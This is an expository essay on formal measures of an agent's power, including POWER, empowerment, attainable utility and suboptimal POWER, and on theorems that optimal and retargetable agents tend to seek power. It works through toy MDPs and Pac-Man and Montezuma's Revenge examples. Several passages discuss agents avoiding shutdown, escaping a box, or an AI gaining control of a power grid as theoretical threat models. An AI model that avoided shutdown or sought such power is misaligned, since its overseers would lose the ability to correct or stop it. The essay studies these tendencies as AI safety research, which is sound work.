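# Formal measures of power and the abilities of limited agents

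## What formal measures of power assume about the agent

A formal measure of power assigns a number to a situation to represent how much an agent, such as a person, robot or program, can bring about in it. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) say such measures could be used in AI safety to recognize an AI system that is amassing power and to track the power that people retain as AI systems spread through society. Other researchers use these measures to give a robot something sensible to do when it has no task, or to stop it from damaging its surroundings while it carries one out.

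Most of these measures assume that the agent always chooses the best action and knows exactly what every action leads to. Real agents achieve less than such an agent would, and the gap is larger in some situations than in others, so the assumption can affect which of two situations counts as more powerful.

### A small example: a house with five rooms

These measures are usually defined in a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations that can occur, and a set of actions. Its transition function gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. A reward function expresses a goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

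Suppose a robot stands in a hall and has two actions, left and right. Left takes it into a closet, and right takes it to a landing. From the landing, left leads to a kitchen and right to a study. The doors to the closet, kitchen and study lock permanently behind the robot, and neither action changes anything once it is inside.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. The value of a policy, from a given state and for a given goal, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere. A robot that goes right and then left from the hall reaches the kitchen after two steps and stays there, which gives a value of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. No policy does better from the hall, so 8.1 is the hall's optimal value for this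 goal. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. A robot that starts in the same hall but flips a coin at each choice ends up in the kitchen one time in four, and its value is about 2.0.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a prominent view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value expresses how well an agent can do on one goal. They therefore average it over many goals and call the result POWER:

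$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here s is the state, 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions R, and V* is the optimal value. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent has no control over already being there. The weights on future rewards (γ, γ², γ³ and so on) add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front scales that total to 1, which turns the sum of rewards into an average.

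If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the closet has a POWER of 1/2, because a robot there receives only the closet's reward, which averages 1/2. The landing has a POWER of 2/3, because from there the robot can settle in whichever of two rooms has the higher reward, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues obtain the same two values in a different environment, for a dead end and for a state with two permanent choices. The hall has a POWER close to 3/4 for a very patient robot (γ near 1), which in effect chooses among three final rooms. For a very impatient robot (γ near 0), it is close to 2/3, because only the next room matters.

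POWER assumes an optimal agent because it uses V*, the maximum value over all policies. This maximum is taken inside the average over goals, so the calculation uses the best policy for each goal. If the robot had to follow one fixed policy whatever its goal, every room in the house would have a POWER of exactly 1/2, because each room's average reward is 1/2. Any POWER above 1/2 comes from the robot matching its actions to its goal, which the formula assumes it does without error.

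POWER also depends on the distribution of goals it averages over. If that distribution puts all reward on the closet, the closet has the highest POWER in the house. Turner and colleagues deal with this by proving comparisons that hold for most ways of permuting rewards among states.

### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from information theory and makes no reference to goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity carries about another, on average. How many bits the actions carry into the readings depends on how often the agent picks each action, and empowerment takes the mix of actions that makes the number largest:

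$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

In this formula, A is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, S′ is what it senses after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of picking each sequence. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. From the hall, the robot can reach three rooms in two steps, so its two-step empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It is 1 bit on the landing and 0 in the closet.

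Unlike POWER, empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. If the kitchen and the study look identical to the robot, the landing's empowerment drops to 0, while its POWER remains 2/3. Salge and colleagues intend this because they want to measure control that the agent can perceive.

The maximum over p(a) has the same role as the optimal policy in POWER. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent is free to act, whatever its actual habits, and count only the influence it could have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a more permissive version in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. They describe the maximizing policy as a way to score the state, not a model of what the person will do.

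Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the score depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the number grows. They acknowledge that an adjusted definition might handle such cases. Their objection does not address the assumption the two measures share, since POWER also contains a maximum.

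### Attainable utility and reachability

A third family of measures comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) define attainable utility as the optimal value of a given reward function, and penalize an agent for changing its attainable utility on a set of auxiliary goals. For the kitchen goal above, attainable utility is 8.1 in the hall, 9 on the landing and 0 in the closet. A robot that turns left in the hall loses all ability to pursue that goal, even if its own task never involved the kitchen.

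Apart from its normalization, POWER is an average of attainable utilities. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that his earlier side-effect method had worked with randomly generated auxiliary goals, but that he could not formally explain why. He wrote the POWER paper to find out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 dissertation, first studies how pursuing one goal affects an agent's ability to pursue others, and then how the structure of the environment gives agents an incentive to seek power.

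Reachability is the special case in which each goal is to reach a particular state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures it under the policy that reaches the state best, with a discount for each step taken. Without discounting, reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the state. With γ at 0.9, the reachability of the kitchen is 0.81 from the hall, 0.9 from the landing and 0 from the closet.

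| Measure | What the maximum ranges over | Hall | Landing | Closet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (γ near 1) | policies, separately for each goal | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment (two steps) | probabilities of picking each action sequence | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Attainable utility of the kitchen goal (γ = 0.9) | policies, for that goal | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Reachability of the kitchen (γ = 0.9) | policies, for that destination | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

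Every number in the table also depends on the true transition function. The definitions don't include the agent's beliefs, so a robot's mistaken belief that the closet door leads to the kitchen would not change any of the numbers. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that calculates its own empowerment from a poor model of the world gets a skewed figure, which they distinguish from its actual empowerment.

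### The safe with 1,000 codes

Suppose a safe has a keypad, and exactly one of the 1,000 possible codes, from 000 to 999, opens it. The agent does not know which. In the simplest version, the agent gets one attempt, and a wrong code locks the safe permanently.

As an MDP, this has one starting state, 1,000 actions and two permanent outcomes, open and bolted. If the code is 417, the action "enter 417" leads to the open safe with probability 1. Some policy therefore opens the safe, and maximizing over policies will select it. The starting state has a POWER of 2/3, the same as the landing. Its empowerment is 1 bit, and the undiscounted reachability of the open safe is 1. By all three measures, the agent can open the safe.

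If two buttons marked "open" and "bolt" replace the keypad, none of the scores changes. But an agent that wants the contents succeeds every time with the buttons and one time in a thousand with the keypad.

### Four idealizations

The phrase "the best policy, given the true transition function" combines four assumptions about the agent. An agent can meet some of them but not others, and small changes to the safe example show each failure separately.

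Perfect choice means that the agent always takes the best action for its goal. An agent that knows the code but hits the wrong key one time in ten enters all three digits correctly with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, yet the measures are calculated as if it never hit a wrong key.

Known dynamics means that the agent knows what each action leads to. The agent in front of the original safe can see the keypad and press any key, but it doesn't know what each sequence does.

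Free computation means that the agent can work out the best policy without using any time or other resources. Suppose a note on the safe gives the code as the last three digits of the billionth prime number. An agent with only a pencil has all the information it needs, but it will not open the safe in time. The five-room house has 2⁵ = 32 policies, while a house with 20 rooms and five actions would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. There are much faster methods than trying every policy, but the work still grows with the number of states, and realistic environments have enormous numbers of states. Computing POWER in principle requires a solution for every goal in the distribution, and Turner and colleagues remark that finding an optimal policy is hard enough for one reward function.

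On the AXRP podcast, Turner gave the example of two weak chess players. Under the formal definition, each has the power to win with certainty, because some line of moves beats the way the other actually plays. He also reported a preliminary result that, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the sum of the players' power falls as they improve. The host, Daniel Filan, found it odd that everyone should be powerful as long as everyone plays badly. This is odd because a weak player cannot compute the winning line and usually does not know how the opponent plays, which is part of the dynamics from that player's point of view.

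An agent with unlimited memory can use everything it has ever observed. Suppose that wrong codes do no harm and the agent may keep trying. If it remembers which codes it has tried, it needs 500.5 attempts on average and never more than 1,000. If it forgets each attempt and guesses at random, it needs 1,000 on average, with no upper limit. The assumption of unlimited memory is easiest to see in the version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, where the maximum covers policies that depend on the whole history. The policies in POWER look only at the present state, which is enough because the state of an MDP contains everything relevant and the agent sees it in full. Turner and colleagues caution that many real-world tasks are only partially observable, and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

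One of these assumptions can be dropped while the rest are kept. Salge and colleagues distinguish state-dependent empowerment, which uses the actual effects of actions in the present state, from context-free empowerment, which averages over all the states the agent might be in. If the hidden code is treated as part of the state, the safe with a single attempt has a state-dependent empowerment of 1 bit. Its context-free empowerment is 0, because every code opens the safe with the same probability of 1/1,000, so the choice of code carries no information about the result. An agent that knows the first digit has about 0.005 bits, and one that knows the first two has about 0.055 bits, so nearly all of the increase comes from learning the last digit. These figures still assume perfect choice and unlimited computation, because the formula still takes the maximum over p(a).

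### Situation alone, or situation and agent

Turner and colleagues raise the difficulty about their own measure in an appendix. There is a policy under which the reader of their paper picks a winning lottery ticket, but they note that this gives the reader little power to win. The reason, they say, is that humans and other bounded agents generally cannot compute optimal policies for arbitrary goals. They sketch a variant, suboptimal POWER, that uses the policies the agent would actually follow.

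The lottery and the safe raise the same question: should power describe the situation alone, or the situation together with the agent in it?

Leaving the agent out has advantages. A score that depends only on the situation stays the same when the agent learns something or gets tired, and it can be used to compare two situations without a theory of the agent's mind. It also sets an upper limit on what any agent can do. The reachability of the kitchen from the closet is 0, so no robot can get there, however clever it is. Turner and colleagues also expect their main conclusions to carry over to agents that are not optimal, and point out that reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones.

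However, we can conclude much less from a high score, as the keypad shows. Not knowing the code lowers the agent's score almost to zero at the keypad but leaves it unchanged at the two buttons, so limited knowledge can change how situations rank. The idealization would do little harm if limited knowledge lowered every score by the same proportion, because the ranking would then stay the same.

Some recent measures start from what the agent can actually do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its axioms for a person's power on their effective ability to attain each of many goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, which is also the empowerment of a deterministic world with k distinguishable outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind and calculate each ability from a model of how the person acts,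 without assuming that they act optimally. In its simplest form, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the probabilities of attaining each goal. Suppose the two goals are to have a safe open and to have it locked. A person who knows the code can attain either with certainty and has 1 bit of power. For a person who does not know the code, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999, which add up to 1 and give 0 bits.

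The idealized measures do take some account of the agent. The list of actions in an MDP reflects what the agent's body can do, and empowerment also depends on its sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment. The measures therefore count the agent's body but not its knowledge or reasoning, a distinction that is hard to defend in the case of the safe. If the safe had a lock, a key in the agent's pocket would be part of the state and would raise the agent's scores, but a memorized code that opened the lock equally well would not. A modeller can treat the key and the code alike by including the agent's memory in the state, but the state then describes the agent as well as its surroundings.

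## Power computed from the agent's own policy

In their appendix, Turner and colleagues sketch a variant called suboptimal POWER. It scores a state using the policy that a particular agent would follow for each goal, whereas POWER uses the best possible policy. Two agents in the same state can therefore have different suboptimal POWER. For example, a key and a memorized code can both open a safe, and suboptimal POWER takes account of both, but only the key raises an agent's POWER.

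In a talk published on the forum LessWrong under his username, TurnTrout, Turner used the example of a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers to explain why he wanted such a measure. The person's average optimal value is probably still high, because some bizarre sequence of movements might incapacitate anyone who sees it, and an optimal policy would begin with that sequence. No person could find it, so Turner proposed asking how well a given learning algorithm, such as one at human level, could pursue many goals from this position.

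### The definition

Turner and colleagues represent the agent by a function called pol. It takes a reward function R and a discount rate γ, and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{R\sim\mathcal D\\ a\sim \text{pol}(R,\gamma)(s)\\ s'\sim T(s,a)}}\Big[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\Big]$$

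The subscripts of the expectation describe a procedure:

1. Draw a goal R from the distribution 𝒟. The rewards must have an upper and a lower limit, so that the average exists.
2. Look up the agent's policy for that goal, pol(R, γ). In state s, this policy assigns a probability to each action. Draw an action a from these probabilities.
3. Draw the next state s′ from the true transition function T.

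V is the discounted sum of rewards the agent obtains from s′ if it keeps following the same policy. Multiplying by 1 − γ\* turns this sum into an average, as the fraction in front of ordinary POWER does. The limit matters only when γ is 1. The sum is then usually infinite, but the product approaches the agent's long-run average reward per step. For any smaller γ, we can replace γ\* with γ.

Ordinary POWER looks different because it starts from the value of s and subtracts R(s). But the value of a policy π in state s is R(s) plus γ times its average value in the next state, so

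$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big[V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,\pi(s))}\big[V_R^{\pi}(s',\gamma)\big]$$

POWER averages the left side over goals, with an optimal π. Suboptimal POWER averages the right side, with pol(R, γ) as π. The two measures are therefore equal if pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, which makes ordinary POWER a special case of suboptimal POWER.

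In the safe example from the previous section, an agent that has one attempt and doesn't know the code can only enter a code at random, whatever its goal. The safe almost always ends up bolted, and the average reward of that outcome is 1/2, so the agent's suboptimal POWER is 1/2. Suboptimal POWER is 2/3 if the keypad is replaced with two buttons marked "open" and "bolt", or if the agent has memorized the code. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 in all of these cases.

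The formula uses the true transition function, so an agent's beliefs affect its score only through the actions they lead it to choose. The function pol can also represent an agent that hits the wrong key or cannot finish a calculation, or a Boltzmann-rational agent, which is more likely to choose better actions but does not always choose the best one.

### Two rooms and two rare buttons

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small environment. We can picture each state as a room and each action as a button. Every room has 10^(10^10) buttons, which is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the starting room, half of the buttons lead to a left room and half to a right room.

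In the left room, half the buttons lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a third end state, another leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. The end states are permanent.

The agent starts with no information, but it can try buttons in a simulator of the environment. It soon learns how to reach both rooms, both end states on the left, and the common end state on the right. It will almost certainly never find the two rare buttons. Even if it had pressed a trillion random buttons per second since the Big Bang, its chance of hitting either one would be about 1 in 10^9,999,999,970.

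Turner and colleagues calculate suboptimal POWER in the starting room, with γ at 1, for three agents: one that presses buttons at random, one that knows everything except how to find the rare buttons, and one that is optimal. They find that the scores are the expected maximum of one, three and five draws from the reward distribution, respectively, because each agent can effectively choose among that many end states. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected maximum of n draws is n/(n + 1), so the scores are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6. The same method gives the scores for the other rooms and for an agent that has found just one of the rare buttons.

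| Agent | Starting room | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses buttons at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Knows everything except the two rare buttons | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Has found one rare button | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An optimal agent has more power in the right room (3/4) than in the left (2/3). An agent that has not found the rare buttons has more power in the left room (2/3) than in the right (1/2). In Turner and colleagues' terms, the second agent seeks suboptimal POWER by going left and ordinary POWER by going right. Each room's scores stay the same at any discount rate above 0, because the next step from either room is permanent.

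The huge number of buttons ensures that the agent stays ignorant, but the reversal would also occur with fewer. With 1,000 buttons in each room, the partly informed agent would have the same scores until it found a rare button.

The reversal doesn't depend on uniform rewards either. Turner and colleagues compare two states by taking any distribution of goals, reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many arrangements favor each state. They prove that, under ordinary POWER, at least as many arrangements favor the right room as the left. The simplest case is a goal that rewards only one of the eight states. An optimal agent does better from the right room for three of these goals and from the left room for two, and the other three are ties. The partly informed agent does better from the left room for two goals and from the right room for one.

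For the partly informed agent, the left room also does at least as well in the count under every other distribution. This agent behaves like an optimal agent in a smaller environment without the two rare buttons, where the theorem favors the left room. Deleting the actions an agent does not know about therefore lets ordinary POWER handle some kinds of ignorance. But each agent then needs its own environment, and the method fails for an agent that presses buttons at random, because no deletion of buttons makes random pressing optimal for every goal.

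### When the two measures must agree

Suboptimal POWER is never higher than POWER. For any goal, the agent's policy earns at most the optimal value from each next state. Its choice of action in the present state is also no better than the best action, even if it randomizes, because an average over actions cannot exceed the largest value among them. The agent's result is therefore at most the optimal result for every goal, and averaging over goals preserves the inequality. If γ is 1, the inequality holds in the limit as γ approaches 1.

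A choice is not similarly guaranteed to raise an agent's score above that of random action. An agent that confuses the two exits of the left room always ends up in the one it likes less. It scores 1/3, the expected minimum of two draws, which is lower than the score of an agent that presses buttons at random.

A condition for the two measures to rank a pair of states in the same order follows from this upper limit. Suppose an agent's suboptimal POWER is at most e below POWER in every state, and state A has more POWER than state B by more than e. Then

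$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(A)\;\ge\;\text{POWER}(A)-e\;>\;\text{POWER}(B)\;\ge\;\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(B)$$

and the agent also has more power in A. The gap only has to exceed e, and not 2e, because limited ability can lower the score of B but never raise it. The proof uses the shortfall only in state A, so it doesn't matter how badly the agent does in B.

For the agent that knows everything except the rare buttons, the shortfall is 0 in the left room, 1/12 in the starting room and 1/4 in the right room, so e is 1/4. The POWER of the left and right rooms differs by only 1/12, which is too little to guarantee that they keep their order for this agent, and the order reverses. The POWER of the starting room and any end state differs by 1/3, so the starting room must still rank higher than an end state for this agent, and it does, with 3/4 against 1/2.

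For the agent that has found one rare button, the shortfall in the right room is 1/12, equal to the gap between the rooms, and the two rooms tie at 2/3. A gap equal to e is therefore not enough. Turner's dissertation has related results for ε-optimal policies, whose value is within ε of the best, including a bound on the POWER of agents that follow them.

How often this guarantee applies depends on how much states differ in POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.01. For such a pair, the guarantee can only apply to an agent that is within 0.01 of optimal, which is a strict requirement in any complicated environment. The guarantee is more useful for irreversible choices, where the gaps can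 be large.

Unlike POWER, suboptimal POWER can differ sharply between neighboring states even when γ is close to 1. Suppose the landing in the five-room house also had a storeroom, with a door that opens from the inside only if the robot lifts the handle while pushing. With γ at 0.99, the POWER of the landing and the storeroom differs by at most 0.01, because an optimal robot can always step back out. For a robot that knows the house well except for this trick, the storeroom is a dead end that scores 1/2, while the landing scores at least 2/3. This seems the right result if we want to know whether the robot would be worse off in the storeroom.

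### An expert with only one goal

Suppose an expert knows the environment with the rare buttons perfectly but pursues only one goal. Its pol is constant, because whatever reward function we put into it, the expert goes right and presses the rare button that leads to the third end state.

With independent uniform rewards, a constant pol scores 1/2 in every state, just as a fixed policy does in the five-room house. So the expert ties with the random agent, even though the expert reaches the third end state every time and the random agent almost never does.

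One response is that the score is correct. If power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, a process that leads to the same outcome under every goal has little power, however reliable it is. A landslide always reaches the valley floor, but we would not call it powerful in this sense. Someone who wanted the fourth end state could not get it by relying on this expert.

The score works much less well for detecting an AI system that is amassing power. The expert's score is 1/2 in the starting room, in the right room and in every end state, so nothing the expert does can change its score. If its one goal required it to take control of a power grid, its suboptimal POWER would be the same before and after, while its ordinary POWER could change.

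The objection also shows that pol is ambiguous. A chess master who always plays to win probably knows how to lose in ten moves. The master scores high if pol returns the best policy the agent knows about for each goal, but if pol returns what the master actually does, it gives the same policy for every goal. To tell these two readings apart, we need to know what the agent would do if it had a different goal.

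Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, raised this problem after the LessWrong talk. He noted that a learning algorithm is naturally a function of a goal, but a trained Atari player is the result of such an algorithm and may have no place to insert a different goal. TurnTrout replied that the idea was a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power, useful even if a person cannot be cleanly split into a goal and a procedure. He agreed that this would be a real concern for anyone computing the measure for an actual agent.

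This reply is reasonable for people, who can take on new aims and usually know something about how to pursue them. But it does not give the measure a clear value for a trained system that cannot take a goal as an input. For such a system, pol would have to be either constant, which understates what the system can do, or a guess about how the system would behave if someone retrained it.

### Choosing a narrower set of goals

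Another way to handle the single-minded expert is to average over fewer goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of reaching the third end state, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the expert scores 1 in the starting room. The random agent and the agent that knows everything except the rare buttons both score almost 0. On AXRP, Turner suggested this kind of narrowing for side-effect penalties, using auxiliary goals of a similar type to the useful part of the agent's objective, such as goals about objects instead of goals about every detail of the world.

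But the ranking of agents then depends on how much we narrow the distribution. Suppose the goal is the expert's own with probability q, and otherwise the rewards are independent and uniform. In the starting room, the expert scores q + (1 − q)/2. The agent that has not found the rare buttons scores 3(1 − q)/4, because it gets nothing when the goal is the third end state. The expert has more power if q is above 1/5 and less if it is below, and neither the environment nor the agents determine the right value of q.

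At the extreme, where q is 1, the result is the expert's value for a single goal, which measures competence at one task. A narrow distribution also requires the evaluator to know which goal the agent has, and in many safety applications the evaluator is uncertain about this.

After the talk, the LessWrong user habryka objected that power seems to appear only under a very specific distribution over goals. TurnTrout answered that, in a system with finitely many states, it is enough to draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution, which requires little information about which goals are reasonable. This answer works well for ordinary POWER, but the same neutral distribution gives the expert a score of 1/2 everywhere, so an evaluator has to choose between a neutral set of goals and one that reveals the expert's ability.

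Counting arrangements of rewards, as Turner and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. Suppose the expert, when placed in the left room, always goes to the first end state. Among goals that reward a single state, the expert does better from the left room on one goal, better from the right room on another, and equally well from both on the rest, so the count favors neither room.

### Where pol comes from

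The definition takes pol as given and does not explain how the agent arrived at its policies, so anyone using it must supply the agent's policy for every goal in the distribution. Ben Pace, another member of LessWrong, asked how to determine which policies a person or an AI system could find. TurnTrout suggested limiting how much data the algorithm receives or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers yet.

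The score also depends on the agent's current pol and doesn't count improvements the agent has yet to make. If the random, partly informed and optimal agents are the same agent at three stages of learning, its score in the starting room rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 although it never moves. Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power by improving pol or by moving to states where its current pol gives a higher score. Experience, computing time and memory can all improve pol.

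The policies that pol can return make this limitation worse, because their action probabilities depend only on the present state. Suppose the safe allows unlimited attempts and the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the safe is open. With γ at 0.999, an agent that tries each code once and remembers its failures scores about 0.63, while an agent that guesses at random each time scores about 0.50. A failed attempt leaves the state unchanged, so pol can represent the random guesser but not the agent that remembers. Including the list of tried codes in the state, as with the memorized code, would fix this.

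Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked a related question after the talk. If an agent in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power already, so how could its power ever increase? TurnTrout agreed that this is a serious issue for power defined by optimal value, since an agent with consistent beliefs does not expect its own power to rise. But the agent can still gain power unexpectedly if escaping is too hard for it and someone else opens the box. Suboptimal POWER also increases when the box is opened, because the agent's own policies cannot get it out of the closed box.

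An agent that uses the snapshot to decide where to go can make an irreversible mistake. Suppose each room has only 1,000 buttons, and the agent hasn't yet found the two rare ones. Its present score is higher in the left room, so it goes left. If it then makes 5,000 random presses in a simulation of the right room, it has about a 99% chance of finding both rare buttons, but its score stays at 2/3 because it cannot go back. If it had waited in the right room and made the same discovery there, its score would have risen from 1/2 to 3/4.

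## Power-seeking results for agents that are not optimal

Researchers in AI safety study power partly because of a claim called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal agents in the paper that defines POWER. Later papers reach similar conclusions under weaker assumptions.

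For an agent that is not optimal, we need to ask both whether it tends to move toward states with many options and whether it can use those options. An optimal agent can use every option it has, so the original theorems did not need to separate these questions.

### What the theorems for optimal agents prove

Suppose only long-run average reward counts (γ = 1) for the robot in the hall of the five-room house. Only its final room then matters, which is the closet if it goes left and the kitchen or the study if it goes right. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three rooms. The closet has the highest reward in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four.

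The argument works for any rewards. Turner and colleagues call the set of all arrangements of a goal's rewards the goal's orbit. If an arrangement makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the closet and the kitchen gives the kitchen the highest reward, which makes right strictly better. The swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so each arrangement that favors left has its own partner that favors right. Going right is therefore optimal or tied for optimal in at least half of the orbit.

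The swap works only if the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, meaning that some exchange of states between the two sides turns every option on the left into an option on the right. When γ is 1, an option is a long-run pattern, such as staying in the kitchen forever. For lower values of γ, the copy must also match step by step. The house does not meet this stricter condition because the closet is one step from the hall and the kitchen is two. The environment with two rare buttons meets it because both rooms are one step from the start and the right room just has an extra end state. Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries the step-by-step version requires are hard to satisfy.

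The version for γ = 1 leads to the result about shutdown. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, then avoiding shutdown is optimal under most arrangements of rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a "game over" state, while a player who walks away can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

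These results count all arrangements equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some arrangements may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also show that an action can lead to more POWER without being optimal for most goals. In one small environment, with uniform rewards and γ at 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

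### The step that requires an optimal agent

Let V_left(R) be the most the robot can get by going left under goal R, let V_right(R) be the most it can get by going right, and let R′ be the goal after the swap. If left is strictly better under R, then

$$V_{\text{right}}(R')\;\ge\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;>\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;\ge\;V_{\text{left}}(R')$$

With rewards of 10 in the closet, 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the study, this becomes 10 ≥ 10 > 5 ≥ 5. The strict inequality is the assumption that left is better. The other two hold because the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, and the best of a set of options is at least as good as any one of them.

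These two outer inequalities rely on optimality because they assume that an additional option never makes the agent worse off. This is true of an agent that always picks the best option, but a limited agent may fail to find the copied option or may confuse it with a worse one. The agent that has not found the two rare buttons cannot carry out the copied option, even though it exists in the environment, so more of the agent's goals favor the left room.

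### Retargetable decision procedures

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with any decision procedure that has an adjustable parameter θ. The parameter could be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or the reward function used in training. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if a single permutation turns every θ for which p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into one for which p(B | θ) > p(A | θ).

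If n permutations do this and always produce different parameter settings, each orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favor B as settings that favor A. The proof again counts partners, but each setting that favors A now has n of them. The proof does not depend on why the procedure responds to the permutation, so the agent does not have to be competent.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has only three outcomes. The player dies to the ghost (set A), or eats a cherry or an apple (set B). The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which again gives six permutations, two for each value that death can have. The table shows the probability that the player survives under several procedures.

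| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Permutations favoring survival / death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational (probability proportional to e^utility) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 4 / 2 |
| Draws two outcomes at random, keeps the better | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 4 / 2 |
| Satisficing (picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 / 0 |
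| Picks an outcome at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6 / 0 |

The procedure that picks the worst outcome survives as often as the one that picks the best. The tendency to survive comes from there being two ways to survive and one way to die, so it is not evidence of competence. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options, and extend it to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. A procedure that always walks into the ghost, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, and neither is the expert that pursues one goal under every reward function.

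### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the theorem to learning algorithms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps. The player starts on a platform in the first room and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

For the first action alone, "down" is one option and the other four form a larger set. An algorithm that tries actions, records their rewards and picks the one with the highest estimate is retargetable from the smaller set to the larger, so for most reward functions it learns something other than "down". But if the player dies unless it goes down the ladder at once, an agent that chooses by the final outcome would go down for most reward functions, because nearly all later outcomes require survival. So the prediction depends on whether we can redirect the procedure among immediate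 actions or among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirection among actions less worrying, but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because it can then have more combinations of points, items and locations. An agent that maximizes a reward for the final screen will therefore leave the room under most permutations. The same is true of an agent that picks a possible final screen at random and follows a policy that reaches it. They distinguish this agent from one that presses buttons at random, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

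Real learning algorithms have to discover how to leave the room. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, did not explore well enough to do this, so changing the item rewards could not redirect it to other rooms. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They argue informally that an algorithm with intermediate ability, which can explore three more rooms, is retargetable too. If it learns to stay for the key, swapping the key's reward with that of a sword in another room will make it learn to leave.

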